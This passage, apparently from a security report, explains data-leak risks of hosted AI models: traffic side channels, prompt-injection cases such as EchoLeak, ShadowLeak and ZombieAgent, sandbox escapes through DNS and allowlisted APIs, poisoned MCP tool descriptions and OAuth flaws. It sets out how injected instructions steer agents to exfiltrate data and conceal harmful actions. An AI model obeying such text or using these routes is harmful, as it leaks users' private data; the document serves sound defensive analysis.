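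Repeated observation helps the attacker. In the internet provider's example, each flag multiplies the odds that the person is asking about the topic by 95. Two flags on the same person would raise the probability from one in 10,000 to about 47%, if the person asked about the topic both times and the classifier's errors were independent. But errors may repeat, because someone who often asks about banking law could trigger the same false alarm each time. A government that only wants a list of people to investigate may also tolerate many false alarms.

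### Padding, batching and injected packets

Padding adds meaningless data to each message to disguise its length. Batching holds back several tokens and sends them together. Injection mixes fake messages with the real ones. A provider can also send messages at a constant rate, which hides the timing of generation. The first three rows of the table use Wei and colleagues' 50-question test at temperature 0.8, where a random guess is right 2% of the time.

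| Defence | Cost | Leakage that remained |
|---|---|---|
| Random padding of up to 48 bytes | Token data grows 5 to 8 times | Close to guessing for LADE and BiLD, 27% to 34% for REST |
| Padding all token data to 1,024 bytes | Token data grows 230 times | No better than guessing |
| Batching tokens from 20 decoding steps | Text appears in slower jumps | 9% to 11% for LADE and BiLD, 52% for REST |
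| Injected packets | Total traffic grows 2 to 3 times | Whisper Leak's score on GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.1% to 93.3% |
| Constant rate, one message every 80 milliseconds | Less than 10% more data and a delay of 4 to 13 milliseconds per token | Token lengths, unless the provider also pads them |

Wei and colleagues counted only the token data when they calculated the 230-fold increase. Carlini and Nasr found about 150 bytes of formatting around each token in Claude's traffic. With that formatting included, a whole message would grow less than eightfold.

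McDonald and Bar Or found that sending tokens in batches of five removed most of the risk for most of the models they tested, but the score for GPT-4o mini fell only from 98.2% to 94.8%. They could not explain why. At 34 tokens per second, the first token in a batch of five would wait about 0.12 seconds for the others, a delay few readers would notice.

Cloudflare adopted random padding in March 2024, after Weiss and colleagues reported their attack. McDonald and Bar Or began warning providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced protections in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI and Microsoft add random text in a field called "obfuscation", and Mistral does the same in a field called "p". Some other providers declined to make changes or never replied. Google, Anthropic and Alibaba were already batching tokens, probably for efficiency.

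Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure too low to be practical, but its test of GPT-4o mini there is weak evidence that the danger has gone. Padding reduced the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against the same model without padding, and its projected precision was 100% at 5% recall. The two experiments used different data, so their scores are not directly comparable. All the results for the 28 models predate the fixes.

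Customers can check whether responses contain a padding field. They can also turn off streaming when nobody needs to watch the text appear, as when an insurer summarises claim letters overnight. A VPN, which sends traffic through another company's encrypted connection, hides the destination from the local network but doesn't normally disguise the sizes and timing of the traffic. Researchers have long used such patterns to identify websites that people visit through VPNs.

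### Self-hosted models on a network

A model that runs on the user's own computer sends no traffic over a network for an observer to record. If staff reach a self-hosted model through an office network or the internet, and it streams its answers, its traffic can leak information in the same way. Wei and colleagues' remote vLLM server was an example. The organisation controls who can watch its internal network, but a colleague or an intruder there may be well placed to watch the traffic.

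Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, ran ten open models on their own hardware and recorded 60,000 encrypted exchanges. A classifier identified the model with 97.7% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Using only the traffic from the model to the user, it also sorted new prompts into six categories, such as code generation and summarisation, with 67.4% accuracy, compared with 16.7% for guessing. The classifier only had to choose among models and categories it already knew, which is easier than monitoring an unrestricted network.

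Hiding only packet sizes or only timing might not help much. Without any packet-size measurements, the classifier still identified the model about 96% of the time, because the grouping of packets contained much of the same information. The classifier could also identify which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on, with 66.5% to 78% accuracy from just one agent's traffic.

An organisation can also undo its provider's protection by putting its own website in front of a hosted model. The provider may pad or batch the tokens it sends to the organisation's server, but the server often removes the padding and streams the tokens to users one by one. In Zhang and colleagues' medical test, a classifier choosing among ten topics was right 73% of the time on traffic from OpenAI's GPT-4o API and 92% of the time on traffic from a chatbot that used a GPT model behind a separate website.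 The organisation therefore has to pad or batch the traffic between its own server and its users, whether it hosts the model itself or buys access.

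## Tools that run on the provider's side

Someone who writes text that a model reads may be able to change what the model does. This is more dangerous when the model can search a mailbox, open web pages or run code. Many providers of hosted services run these tools on their own machines, where customers have little power to block or record what the tools do.

### The tool-call loop

A language model only produces text, so it needs other software to act for it. Take an insurer that has connected a hosted model to its mailbox and asks for a summary of a new claim:

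1. The platform sends the model the request, along with descriptions of the available tools, such as one that searches email and one that opens web pages.
2. The model writes a tool call, in this case a search for the claim number.
3. The platform runs the search and receives the matching emails.
4. The platform adds the text of those emails to the prompt and runs the model again.
5. The model writes either another tool call, which repeats the loop, or its final answer.

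An agent is a system that repeats this loop until it finishes a task. One task can take dozens of rounds, and users often look only at the final answer.

The weak point is step 4, because the insurer's request and the emails reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Platforms mark where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more authority than a tool's output, but this is a learned tendency that can fail. Willison (2025) explains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models cannot reliably judge an instruction's importance by where it came from. If one of the emails contains a request to forward the last ten claims to an outside address, the model may write a tool call that does so. The platform then runs the call, which looks just like one the user wanted.

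### Prompt injection and the three conditions for theft

Prompt injection means putting instructions into text that a model processes, so that the model follows them against the wishes of the people it is working for. In a direct attack, the user types the instructions, usually to override the developer's rules. In an indirect attack, the instructions arrive through a tool, for example in an email, a web page or a file. NIST, the US standards agency, also calls this agent hijacking. Indirect injection is the greater danger for customers with connected tools, because it lets a stranger attack them.

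An attacker who wants to steal data this way needs three things together, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta":

- Private data. The agent can read something worth stealing, such as the insurer's claims.
- Untrusted content. The attacker can get text in front of the model.
- A way out. The agent can send information to a place where the attacker can collect it.

An attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent reads hostile content, has access to private data and can send data out. An agent that reads hostile web pages but has no private data has nothing to leak. If an agent can't send data out, the worst it can do is mislead its own user or damage files it can edit.

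Many ordinary tools satisfy more than one condition. A mailbox holds private data, and anyone can send a message to it. If the agent can also send email, an attacker can steal data through that one connector. Web browsing exposes the agent to untrusted content and can also leak data, because opening a page sends its address to the site's owner, and the agent can put stolen text in the address.

### What changes when the provider runs the tools

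If the insurer's own program runs the tools, every tool call passes through a machine the insurer controls. The program can block emails to outsiders and access to unknown websites, and it can keep a full record.

The insurer loses most of this control when the provider runs the tools. Its firewall records an encrypted connection between an employee's computer and the provider, which looks much the same whether the model is summarising a claim or copying the mailbox. The request that carries the data to the attacker goes out from the provider's data centre, without crossing the insurer's network. Some services return the search terms or code that a hosted tool used, which customers can save, but others return little more than the answer. The mail system may log that the provider read some messages, but the connector also reads messages in normal use, so such an entry alone doesn't indicate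 an attack.

Connectors also keep their access between tasks. An employee approves the connection once, the provider stores a credential, and the agent can then read the employee's mailbox even when their computer is off.

Hosting has some advantages too. Code that runs in the provider's sandbox cannot directly infect the customer's computers, and a provider can fix a flaw for all its customers at once.

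### EchoLeak: an email that could empty Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their company's emails, documents and chats. In January 2025 the security company Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could steal this material by sending one email. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, a case study of the flaw, show that the attack had to get past several protections in a row:

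1. The attacker sent an employee an email with instructions for Copilot. Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injection, but the wording read like advice to a human colleague, and the classifier missed it.
2. The employee later asked Copilot about a related subject. Copilot's search found the attacker's email and added it to the prompt beside the company's own documents.
3. Copilot followed the instructions and put private information into the address of an image in its answer. A filter should have removed outside links, but it didn't recognise the format of this one.
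4. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically. It accepted images only from approved sites, but one of those was a Microsoft service that could pass the request on to the attacker.

Researchers call the attack "zero-click" because the employee didn't have to open the email or click anything. It still worked only if the employee used Copilot and Copilot retrieved the attacker's email. An attacker could make retrieval more likely by covering many subjects in one long email.

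According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, the attack could take any data in Copilot's context, meaning whatever Copilot had gathered to answer the question. Microsoft finished its patch in May 2025, about four months after the report, and customers didn't need to install anything. Customers didn't know about the flaw during those four months, so they could have protected themselves only by limiting what Copilot could read. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* gives the flaw a severity of 9.3 out of 10 and reports no evidence that criminals used it.

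### ShadowLeak and its successor

The stolen data in EchoLeak left through the employee's browser, so a company that inspected its own web traffic had some chance of noticing. It had no such chance with ShadowLeak, which affected ChatGPT's Deep Research feature. Deep Research spends several minutes gathering material and writing a report, and it can read a user's Gmail through a connector.

The security company Radware found that an attacker could hide instructions for ChatGPT's Deep Research agent in an email to the user. ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025) mentions tiny fonts and white text on a white background, which people overlook but software can read. When the user asked Deep Research to go through their inbox, the agent read the hidden text, collected personal details from other emails and opened a web address that contained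 them. The agent did all of this on OpenAI's servers. Radware's technology chief said that victims had no way to know about the attack.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. The fix stopped ChatGPT from adding anything to a web address it found in an email, so the agent could no longer attach stolen text.

In January 2026 the same company published ZombieAgent, an attack that got around the fix. The attacker's email supplied a list of complete web addresses, one for each letter and digit. The agent opened these addresses unchanged, in an order that spelled out the data. Sending a nine-digit identity number would take nine visits. By then OpenAI had blocked this method too, by stopping the agent from opening links from emails unless they appear in a public index or the user has typed them into the chat.

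The sequence shows why it is hard to close a data leak completely. An outsider who can see which of several actions an agent takes learns something from the choice. If the agent can choose from 36 addresses, each visit reveals about five bits.

### Ways out of a code sandbox

Many hosted models can write and run programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. The provider runs each program in a sandbox and usually restricts its network access to destinations on an outbound allowlist. Researchers have found three kinds of gap in these allowlists.

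Limiting a sandbox to a list of approved destinations may not prevent data theft, because an attacker may have an account at one of them. In October 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger showed that Claude's code sandbox could reach Anthropic's API, which was on its list. Injected instructions could make code in the sandbox upload a user's files there with the attacker's API key, which put them in the attacker's account. The list worked as designed, but it checked only the destination's name, not which account received the data.

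A program can also leak data through the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. Looking up a name can send a query containing that name to a server controlled by the name's owner. In early 2026 the security company Check Point reported that ChatGPT's code sandbox blocked ordinary connections but allowed DNS queries, so a program could send out a user's messages or files by hiding them in the names it looked up. OpenAI fixed the problem in February.

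The filter itself may have a flaw. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes research that the startup AIR published on 12 October about Vercel Sandbox, a widely used tool for running code in isolation. An agent could exploit the way servers handle digital certificates, the files that prove a site's identity, to send data outside the approved network. AIR presented this as a danger from agents that go rogue on their own, but an agent following an injected instruction could exploit the same flaw.

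Given these demonstrations by researchers, a customer who reads "no internet access" in a product description should ask whether the restriction covers DNS, certificate checks and the provider's own services. None of the demonstrations shows that a customer lost data.

### Agents that run without supervision

The attacks of 2025 depended on a user starting a task, but newer products can start tasks themselves. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI had opened Dots, its personal agents, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Without waiting for a request, Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any account the user connects. CNA reported in October that Meta's competing agent, Muse, had gained more than 10 million accounts in the US and Canada in its first month and a half.

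Connecting a mailbox to an agent of this kind meets all three conditions for data theft. The agent may also process a hostile message overnight, when nobody would notice an odd delay or an unexpected page visit.

Some agents keep notes between tasks. If an injected instruction gets into those notes, it can influence later work even after the user deletes the email it came from. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes four attacks on AI agents that separate research teams demonstrated within ten days in July 2026. One poisoned an agent's memory, and another affected Claude for Chrome, which lets Anthropic's model operate a web browser.

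An attacker may be able to create a new agent instead of hijacking an existing one. Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts warn ChatGPT's Workspace Agent Builder can be hijacked*, reports that a single phishing link could have let an attacker take over the tool companies use to build agents in ChatGPT and create malicious ones. Such an agent would run in OpenAI's cloud, so cleaning the computer of the employee who clicked the link would not remove it.

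Most public cases of indirect prompt injection still come from researchers, but *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing tools for these attacks.

### How often injections succeed

A success rate means little unless the number of attempts is also given. Most attackers can send fifteen different emails, which gives them a better chance of succeeding than sending only one.

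Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) contains the most detailed recent figures. Gray Swan, an AI security startup, tested models with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. The attacks came from public competitions, had worked on several models, and were designed to make agents leak private data, destroy files, compromise a system or move money.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
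|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer | | | 9.2% |
| Most other developers' models | | | 24% to 53% |

Attackers' success rate against Fable 5.1 depended heavily on the kind of task. Given fifteen attempts, they succeeded in 4.1% of cases when the model operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking, 0.3% when it was coding, and 0.0% when it called tools directly, which is how most connectors work.

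The test ran the Claude models without Anthropic's defences against injection, so the company's products may do better. However, the attacks were a fixed collection that had already worked on other models. An attacker who studies Fable 5.1 and writes new attacks for it could succeed more often than these figures suggest. The score also depends on which attacks are in the collection. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives Opus 5 a rate of 2.0% after fifteen attempts on an earlier version of the test. Anthropic's September figure of 4.8% came after Gray Swan's data had grown by nine scenarios and 670 attacks.

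Anthropic's other filters sometimes route requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and this happened in about half of Fable 5.1's coding runs. The older model was tricked in one of 1,653 runs and Fable 5.1 in four of 5,471. These rates are nearly equal, but with so few failures the true rates could differ several-fold.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5, released three weeks later, performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test.

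TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports on three versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI tested in August 2026. Indirect attacks succeeded in an average of 3.77% of attempts against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Direct attacks on Sol by GPT-Red, a model that OpenAI trained to find weaknesses, succeeded about 0.05% of the time. These figures cannot be used to rank GPT-5.6 against Claude because the attacks and tasks differ.

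The most independent evidence is a little older and comes from a Gray Swan competition described in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026), in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models. To win, an attacker had to make the agent do something harmful without leaving any trace of it in the final answer. Every model failed at least some of the time. The concealment makes this result more worrying, because a user who sees a normal answer has no reason to investigate.

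### Why a rate of one in a thousand still matters

As with canary tokens, small chances add up over many attempts. If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a single attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time, the rate for Fable 5.1, an attacker who sends the same agent one hostile email a day has a 31% chance of succeeding at least once within a year. If the rate is 3.77%, the chance passes 50% after 19 emails.

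The formula is too pessimistic for a single target because repeated attempts are not fully independent. VentureBeat reports that in February 2026 a single attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a computer through its screen. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would have reached 98% within 20 attempts. It was only 78.6% after 200, so some tasks must have been much harder to attack than others.

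Attacks are much easier when the attacker doesn't care who the victims are. If a malicious email hijacks 0.1% of the agents that receive it, sending it to 10,000 agents would hijack ten on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. Sending it to all the users of a service with 10 million users would hijack about 10,000 agents. Sending more email costs almost nothing, and the attacker needs no information about the victims.

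Hosting can make attacks more likely to succeed, because every customer of a service may be using the same model with the same hidden instructions. An attacker can open an ordinary account, try messages on their own agent until one works reliably, and then send it to other people. The risk then depends on the success rate of the best message the attacker can find, which may be far higher than the average rate in a test. The provider can detect some of these attempts, and can stop a working attack for all customers by updating the model.

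A successful injection doesn't always cause a loss. The agent must also have access to something valuable and a working way to send it out, and other safeguards may stop the harmful action. TechRepublic likewise notes that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in real use.

### Training, classifiers and confirmation

Developers train models on examples of prompt injection so that they learn to treat a tool's output as information rather than instructions. This protects every task without extra work by the customer, and it probably explains most of the improvement between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, since Gray Swan tested both without special injection filters. Training makes attacks less likely to succeed but cannot rule them out. The Decoder reports that attacks failed against Opus 5 in all 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios, but a model that was vulnerable in 2% of such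 scenarios would still have about a 7% chance of passing all 129. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Anthropic uses one kind of classifier to inspect what tools return before the model acts on it, and another to block dangerous tool calls. Claude Code now uses both by default. If each independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both. But their mistakes may coincide, since an instruction that resembles ordinary office work can look harmless at both points. Safeguards helped but did not solve the problem in the tests of Opus 4.6, where they reduced the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

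Published defences based on training or filtering have often done well against known attacks but failed when researchers designed new attacks to defeat them.

User confirmation requires a person to approve an action before the model takes it. This works well for rare, serious actions, such as a payment or an email to a new address. It works poorly for browsing, because a research agent may open hundreds of pages and a user cannot tell which URL contains stolen text. People also get tired of approving actions. In most of the sessions that passed through Liu and colleagues' decoy routers, the coding agent was running commands without asking for approval. A confirmation message helps most when the platform, not the model, writes it and it shows exactly what data will be sent and to whom.

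### Outbound limits and designs that separate instructions from data

An outbound allowlist doesn't depend on recognising an attack, so it works even if the model has been completely fooled. EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and the sandbox cases show the kinds of gap to look for. A list is safer if it is short and checks the receiving account, not just the destination's name. On a hosted service, the provider enforces the list, and the customer can change it only if the product has a setting for it. OpenAI introduced one such setting, Lockdown Mode, for ChatGPT in February 2026. It limits browsing to stored copies of web pages, so the agent sends no requests to live sites but may miss recent information.

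A different approach is to stop untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions at all. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues, a group from Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich, published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Suppose the insurer asks an agent to find a repair estimate in its email and send it to the claims manager. CaMeL handles this in four steps:

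1. A planning model reads only the insurer's request and writes a short program: find the email, extract the estimate, send it to the claims manager. It never sees the emails.
2. A second model reads the emails and extracts the estimate. It has no tools, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot make it send anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels each piece of data with its source and with the people who may see it.
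4. Before each tool call, the software compares the labels with the insurer's rules. It might allow the estimate to go to the claims manager but refuse to send it to an address that came from an unknown sender's email.

CaMeL's protection comes from ordinary software that applies fixed rules, so clever wording cannot override it. On AgentDojo, a collection of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection.

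Even with these guarantees, a hostile email can still make the second model extract a false figure, and the program will then send the wrong estimate to the intended recipient. Somebody also has to write the rules, and if they are too strict, users will constantly have to approve actions. The design works poorly for requests such as "do whatever this email asks", where the plan depends on the untrusted text. An always-on agent receives many such requests.

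Customers of a hosted agent usually cannot rebuild it in this way, but they can separate its tools. The insurer could let one agent read claims without web access and another search the web without access to the mailbox or the first agent's notes. An employee would have to copy facts between them, which is slower, but an agent that read a hostile email would have no way to send data out. For the most sensitive data, the insurer can also run the tools in its own program and use the hosted model only to propose calls, so that its own network filters and logs apply again.

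## Third-party plug-ins and tool servers

Many of the tools that hosted models call belong to outside developers rather than to the customer or the model's provider. These developers write the tools, often run them too, and may hold credentials that give access to the customer's accounts.

### From ChatGPT plugins to MCP servers

In March 2023, OpenAI introduced plugins that let ChatGPT use other companies' services, for example to search for flights or edit a document. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner explain in *LLM Platform Security* (2023) that each developer supplied one description for people and another for the model, which used it to decide when to call the plugin. OpenAI reviewed plugins before listing them in its store and said it would remove any that changed. But plugins ran on their developers' own servers, so a developer could change the code behind an approved description without telling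 anyone.

OpenAI later replaced plugins with actions, which work in much the same way. Actions are used inside custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that users set up for particular jobs. The person who builds the GPT chooses which outside service it calls.

MCP, which Anthropic released in November 2024, lets one tool server work with many companies' AI products. A local MCP server is a program on the user's computer, while a remote one runs on the developer's machines. Anyone can publish in the public MCP registry, which had 21,643 servers in August 2026. Kraishan (2026) notes in *Same Name, Different Server* that the registry largely lacks the signing and automated malware checks of older software registries. Some directories list tools without running them, such as AWS Marketplace, which lists an MCP server that the work-management company Asana runs.

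| Kind of tool | Who reviews it | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT plugin | OpenAI, before listing it | The plugin's developer |
| Action in a custom GPT | The GPT's builder, and OpenAI if the GPT is in its public store | The owner of the service it calls |
| MCP server from the public registry | Often nobody except the customer | The customer if it is local, the developer if it is remote |
| App in an AI company's directory | The AI company, before listing it | Usually the app's developer |

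### The first systematic study

Iqbal and colleagues listed attacks known from websites, phones and smart-home devices, then worked out how plugins, users and the AI platform could use them against one another. They checked the list against 268 plugins in OpenAI's store in June 2023 and revised it as they found new problems.

Iqbal and colleagues grouped attacks involving ChatGPT plugins by who attacks whom and for what purpose. They found 35 plugins that could collect excessive personal data, 27 that could help someone take over a user's account and 12 that could intercept requests meant for another plugin. One plugin for managing servers asked users for their passwords or private keys. The description of Expedia's travel plugin included an instruction to always use it for travel questions, and ChatGPT did so even when two competing plugins were installed. These figures count plugins with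 a risky capability. The researchers did not establish that any developer meant harm, and some of the problems may have been bugs.

OpenAI replied that the issues did not pose a security risk to its platform. The researchers disagreed. They learned that at least one plugin's developer had also reported, without result, a problem that only OpenAI could fix.

Since then, tools have spread beyond a single store, so no company can withdraw a bad one from every product that uses it. Some tools now run as local MCP servers, which are programs with the user's own permissions. Login rules have also become stricter. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* that the first MCP specification required no login for remote servers, and that a March 2025 revision adopted OAuth, a standard for granting access to accounts.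 But the model still usually reads every connected tool's description in one prompt, which causes the next problem.

### A description with hidden instructions

Iqbal and colleagues found a mild example in AMZPRO, a plugin that helped people write product listings for Amazon. Its description included an instruction to reply only in English. After a user enabled the plugin, ChatGPT answered an Urdu question in English, even though it had not called the plugin.

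Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed how an attacker could use the same weakness, which the company named tool poisoning. Its researchers built a tool described as adding two numbers and connected it to the coding agent Cursor. The description also contained instructions to read files of passwords and keys and send their contents along with the numbers, and Cursor's model did so. Cursor asked the user to approve the call, but its confirmation window did not show the stolen key.

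In a second test, the attack didn't require the model to call the malicious tool. The tool's description contained a false rule about a trusted email tool, and the model then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. A company therefore can't judge a tool only by what it can do, because its description may change how the model uses other tools.

Such descriptions seem to be rare, but the evidence is limited. Kraishan scanned source code for 14,353 servers in the public registry and found no openly malicious descriptions, which puts their likely maximum share at 0.027%. The scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, though. Counting only those would raise the maximum to about 0.09%, and the scanner could still have missed disguised instructions.

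*Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) lists 47 of 414 live servers (11%) under tool poisoning, a category that also includes tools whose definitions change during a session. The study's categories other than missing authentication contain 275 results, but it produced only 68 reportable vulnerabilities, so many of the 47 may not be real attacks.

### A tool that changes after approval

In 2025 a developer published an MCP server called postmark-mcp on npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. It let AI assistants send email through Postmark, an email delivery service that had no connection with the package. The first 15 versions worked normally, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a hidden copy of every email to the developer's server.

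ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the malicious version to 17 September 2025. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, recorded it as malicious nine days later. Koi, the security company that found the code, guessed that about 300 organisations were using the package and losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi assumed that one in five of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads represented an active organisation. ThaiCERT puts total downloads at just over 1,643, but none of these figures measures how many people installed the malicious version. The developer deleted the package from npm, but that did not remove it from computers where it was already installed.

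The developer of a remote server can change it without users installing anything. Microsoft (2026) describes an attack in which a finance team approves an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. The server's developer later adds a hidden instruction to the tool's description, and the team's agent starts attaching the last 30 unpaid invoices to its requests. The tool's name stays the same, its answers look normal, and in some configurations the new description takes effect without a fresh approval. Microsoft uses this example to illustrate a technique seen in 2026 and names no victim.

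Kraishan measured how often registry entries change. Of 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 40.6% had changed their description or destination but kept the same identifiers. About nine in ten of these had a rewritten description, which may be ordinary editing. More worryingly, 370 servers (4.2%) had moved their remote address to a different host under the same name. Most had probably changed hosting company, but neither the registry nor the customer's software can distinguish such a move from a takeover.

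These figures understate how much tools change, because the registry keeps no record of tool definitions, including the descriptions that models read.

### A server that mixed up its customers

Asana launched an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that AI assistants could search and update its customers' projects. On 4 June it found a bug that could have shown one organisation's data to users in another. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) reports that the bug affected about 1,000 customers and could have exposed data such as task details, comments and uploaded files.

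Asana said nobody had hacked its systems. UpGuard (2025), a security company, reported no sign that anyone had exploited the bug or viewed another organisation's data. Asana notified customers on 16 June, 12 days after finding the bug, and asked them to delete any data that wasn't theirs. According to SANS's *NewsBites*, the server was offline until 17 June, and Asana reset every connection, so users had to reconnect by hand.

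Asana's customers were exposed to the bug even though they had chosen a well-known company's own server. Lyons reports that Asana's incident notice did not explain the coding error, so outsiders can't tell which check would have caught it. Unlike in Cloudflare's GLM-5.3 leak, the wrong data came from the tool, so even a model that worked perfectly could have included it in an answer. Copies could then remain in the assistant's chat history and the model provider's logs, where Asana could not delete them.

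### What an OAuth token permits

OAuth lets people give a program limited access to an account without revealing their password. Suppose an insurer's employee connects a mailbox to a tool server:

1. The tool server sends the employee to the mail company's login page with a list of requested permissions, called scopes, such as reading or sending mail.
2. The employee logs in and approves them.
3. The mail company sends a one-time code to an address registered for the tool server.
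4. The tool server exchanges the code for an access token, a secret string that it attaches to each later request.

Anyone who holds the token can usually do everything the approved scopes allow, so a thief who copies it needs neither the employee's password nor the code from their phone. Access tokens often expire within hours, but many services also issue a refresh token, which can be exchanged for new access tokens and may work for months or until someone revokes it.

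Step 3 can go wrong on MCP servers. Many let AI programs register automatically, because the servers' developers can't arrange a connection with every program in advance. If a server accepts any return address, an attacker can register their own address and send the employee a link to the genuine login page. When the employee approves the request, the code goes to the attacker. Zhou and colleagues found flaws in automatic registration on 115 of the 119 servers they tested.

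A server with broad rights can also act for users who lack those rights. Suppose the insurer's tool server uses one token that opens every claim, and a receptionist asks the assistant for a file that only investigators may read. The claims system checks only the server's token, so it returns the file. Security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. A separate token for each user would solve it, because the claims system would check the receptionist's own rights.

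Separate tokens do not help when an outsider's text directs the model. Willison (2025) describes a demonstration against the MCP server of Atlassian, which makes project management and support software. An outsider submitted a support ticket containing a prompt injection. When an employee asked an AI assistant to process the ticket, the assistant followed the outsider's instructions using the employee's own token and rights, and could copy internal data into the ticket for the outsider to read.

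### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites. Its owner, Salesloft, held OAuth tokens that connected Drift to customers' Salesforce accounts, where many companies store sales and support records. McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft* reports that intruders had access to Salesloft's development platform between March and June 2025 and stole tokens for Salesforce, Google Workspace and other services.

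The intruders used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts between 8 and 18 August. On 9 August they also opened a small number of Google Workspace mailboxes, according to Wiz. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. Salesforce treated requests made with the tokens as coming from Drift, so the intruders did not need to exploit a flaw in Salesforce or trick the chatbot with a prompt.

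ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that the thieves wanted AWS keys and access tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. The records they took included support cases, where people sometimes paste such secrets. A stolen Drift token could therefore lead to a break-in at a service that had never been connected to Drift.

Customers learned about the theft late. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that on 20 August Salesloft asked them to reconnect Drift to Salesforce because of a security issue, without mentioning that anyone had stolen tokens. Google issued a public warning on 26 August, eight days after the last known theft. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens and removed Drift from AppExchange, Salesforce's app store.

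### Three surveys of MCP servers in 2026

| Survey | How it found servers | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Every entry in the public registry in August, with source code for 14,353 of 21,643 | 11.1% had at least one apparent serious weakness, or about 7.6% after correction for false alarms |
| Zhou and colleagues | Two search engines for internet-connected systems, which led to 7,973 live remote servers | 40.55% let anyone use their tools without logging in |
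| Padilla | Eleven public sources in July, which led to 640 live servers, 414 of them tested | 91.8% did not use OAuth, and the tests led to 68 reportable vulnerabilities |

The figures on missing authentication look inconsistent partly because they measure different things. A server without OAuth may still require a fixed key, as 29% of Zhou and colleagues' servers did. In the one round of searches where Padilla counted servers that exposed tools without any credential, 106 of 464 (23%) did so. Kraishan found code that could leave a server open to strangers in 9.6% of cases, or 6.8% after correction, but did not test whether anyone was running those servers on the internet.

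A tool server that requires no login isn't always dangerous. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of such servers, and most were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's internal customer database, from which any visitor could have retrieved more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

Zhou and colleagues found at least one flaw in each of the 119 OAuth servers they tested in detail. They started with 2,428 servers that used OAuth and kept only those that allowed automatic registration and a complete test. This excluded 316 servers with strict company access controls, which may be better protected. The result is strong evidence that flaws are common on servers open to new users, but it doesn't show that every OAuth server has one.

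Excess permissions are harder to measure. Kraishan's scanner flagged overly broad access in 0.88% of servers, but only 10 of the 42 cases checked by hand were real, which reduces the estimate to 0.21%. Padilla counted 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls, but a count of tools doesn't show what share of servers had the problem. None of these figures measures how often users approve more OAuth scopes than a tool needs.

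A tool server's popularity is a poor guide to its safety. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of weaknesses in its code. Of the most popular tenth of servers, 7.5% had an apparent serious weakness.

### Which protection prevents which failure

| Protection | Hidden instructions | Change after approval | Mixed-up customers | Stolen tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
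| Store review | Can catch visible ones | Only if the store checks every update | Unlikely to help | No |
| Signing | No | Shows who made the change | No | No |
| Version pinning | No, if they were there at the start | Yes for a local package, only partly for a remote server | No | No |
| Narrow permissions | Limit the damage | Limit the damage | Limit what can leak | Limit what the thief can reach |
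| Per-user tokens | Limit the damage to one user's access | Same | Only if the service checks the user on every request | Little help if one company stores them all |

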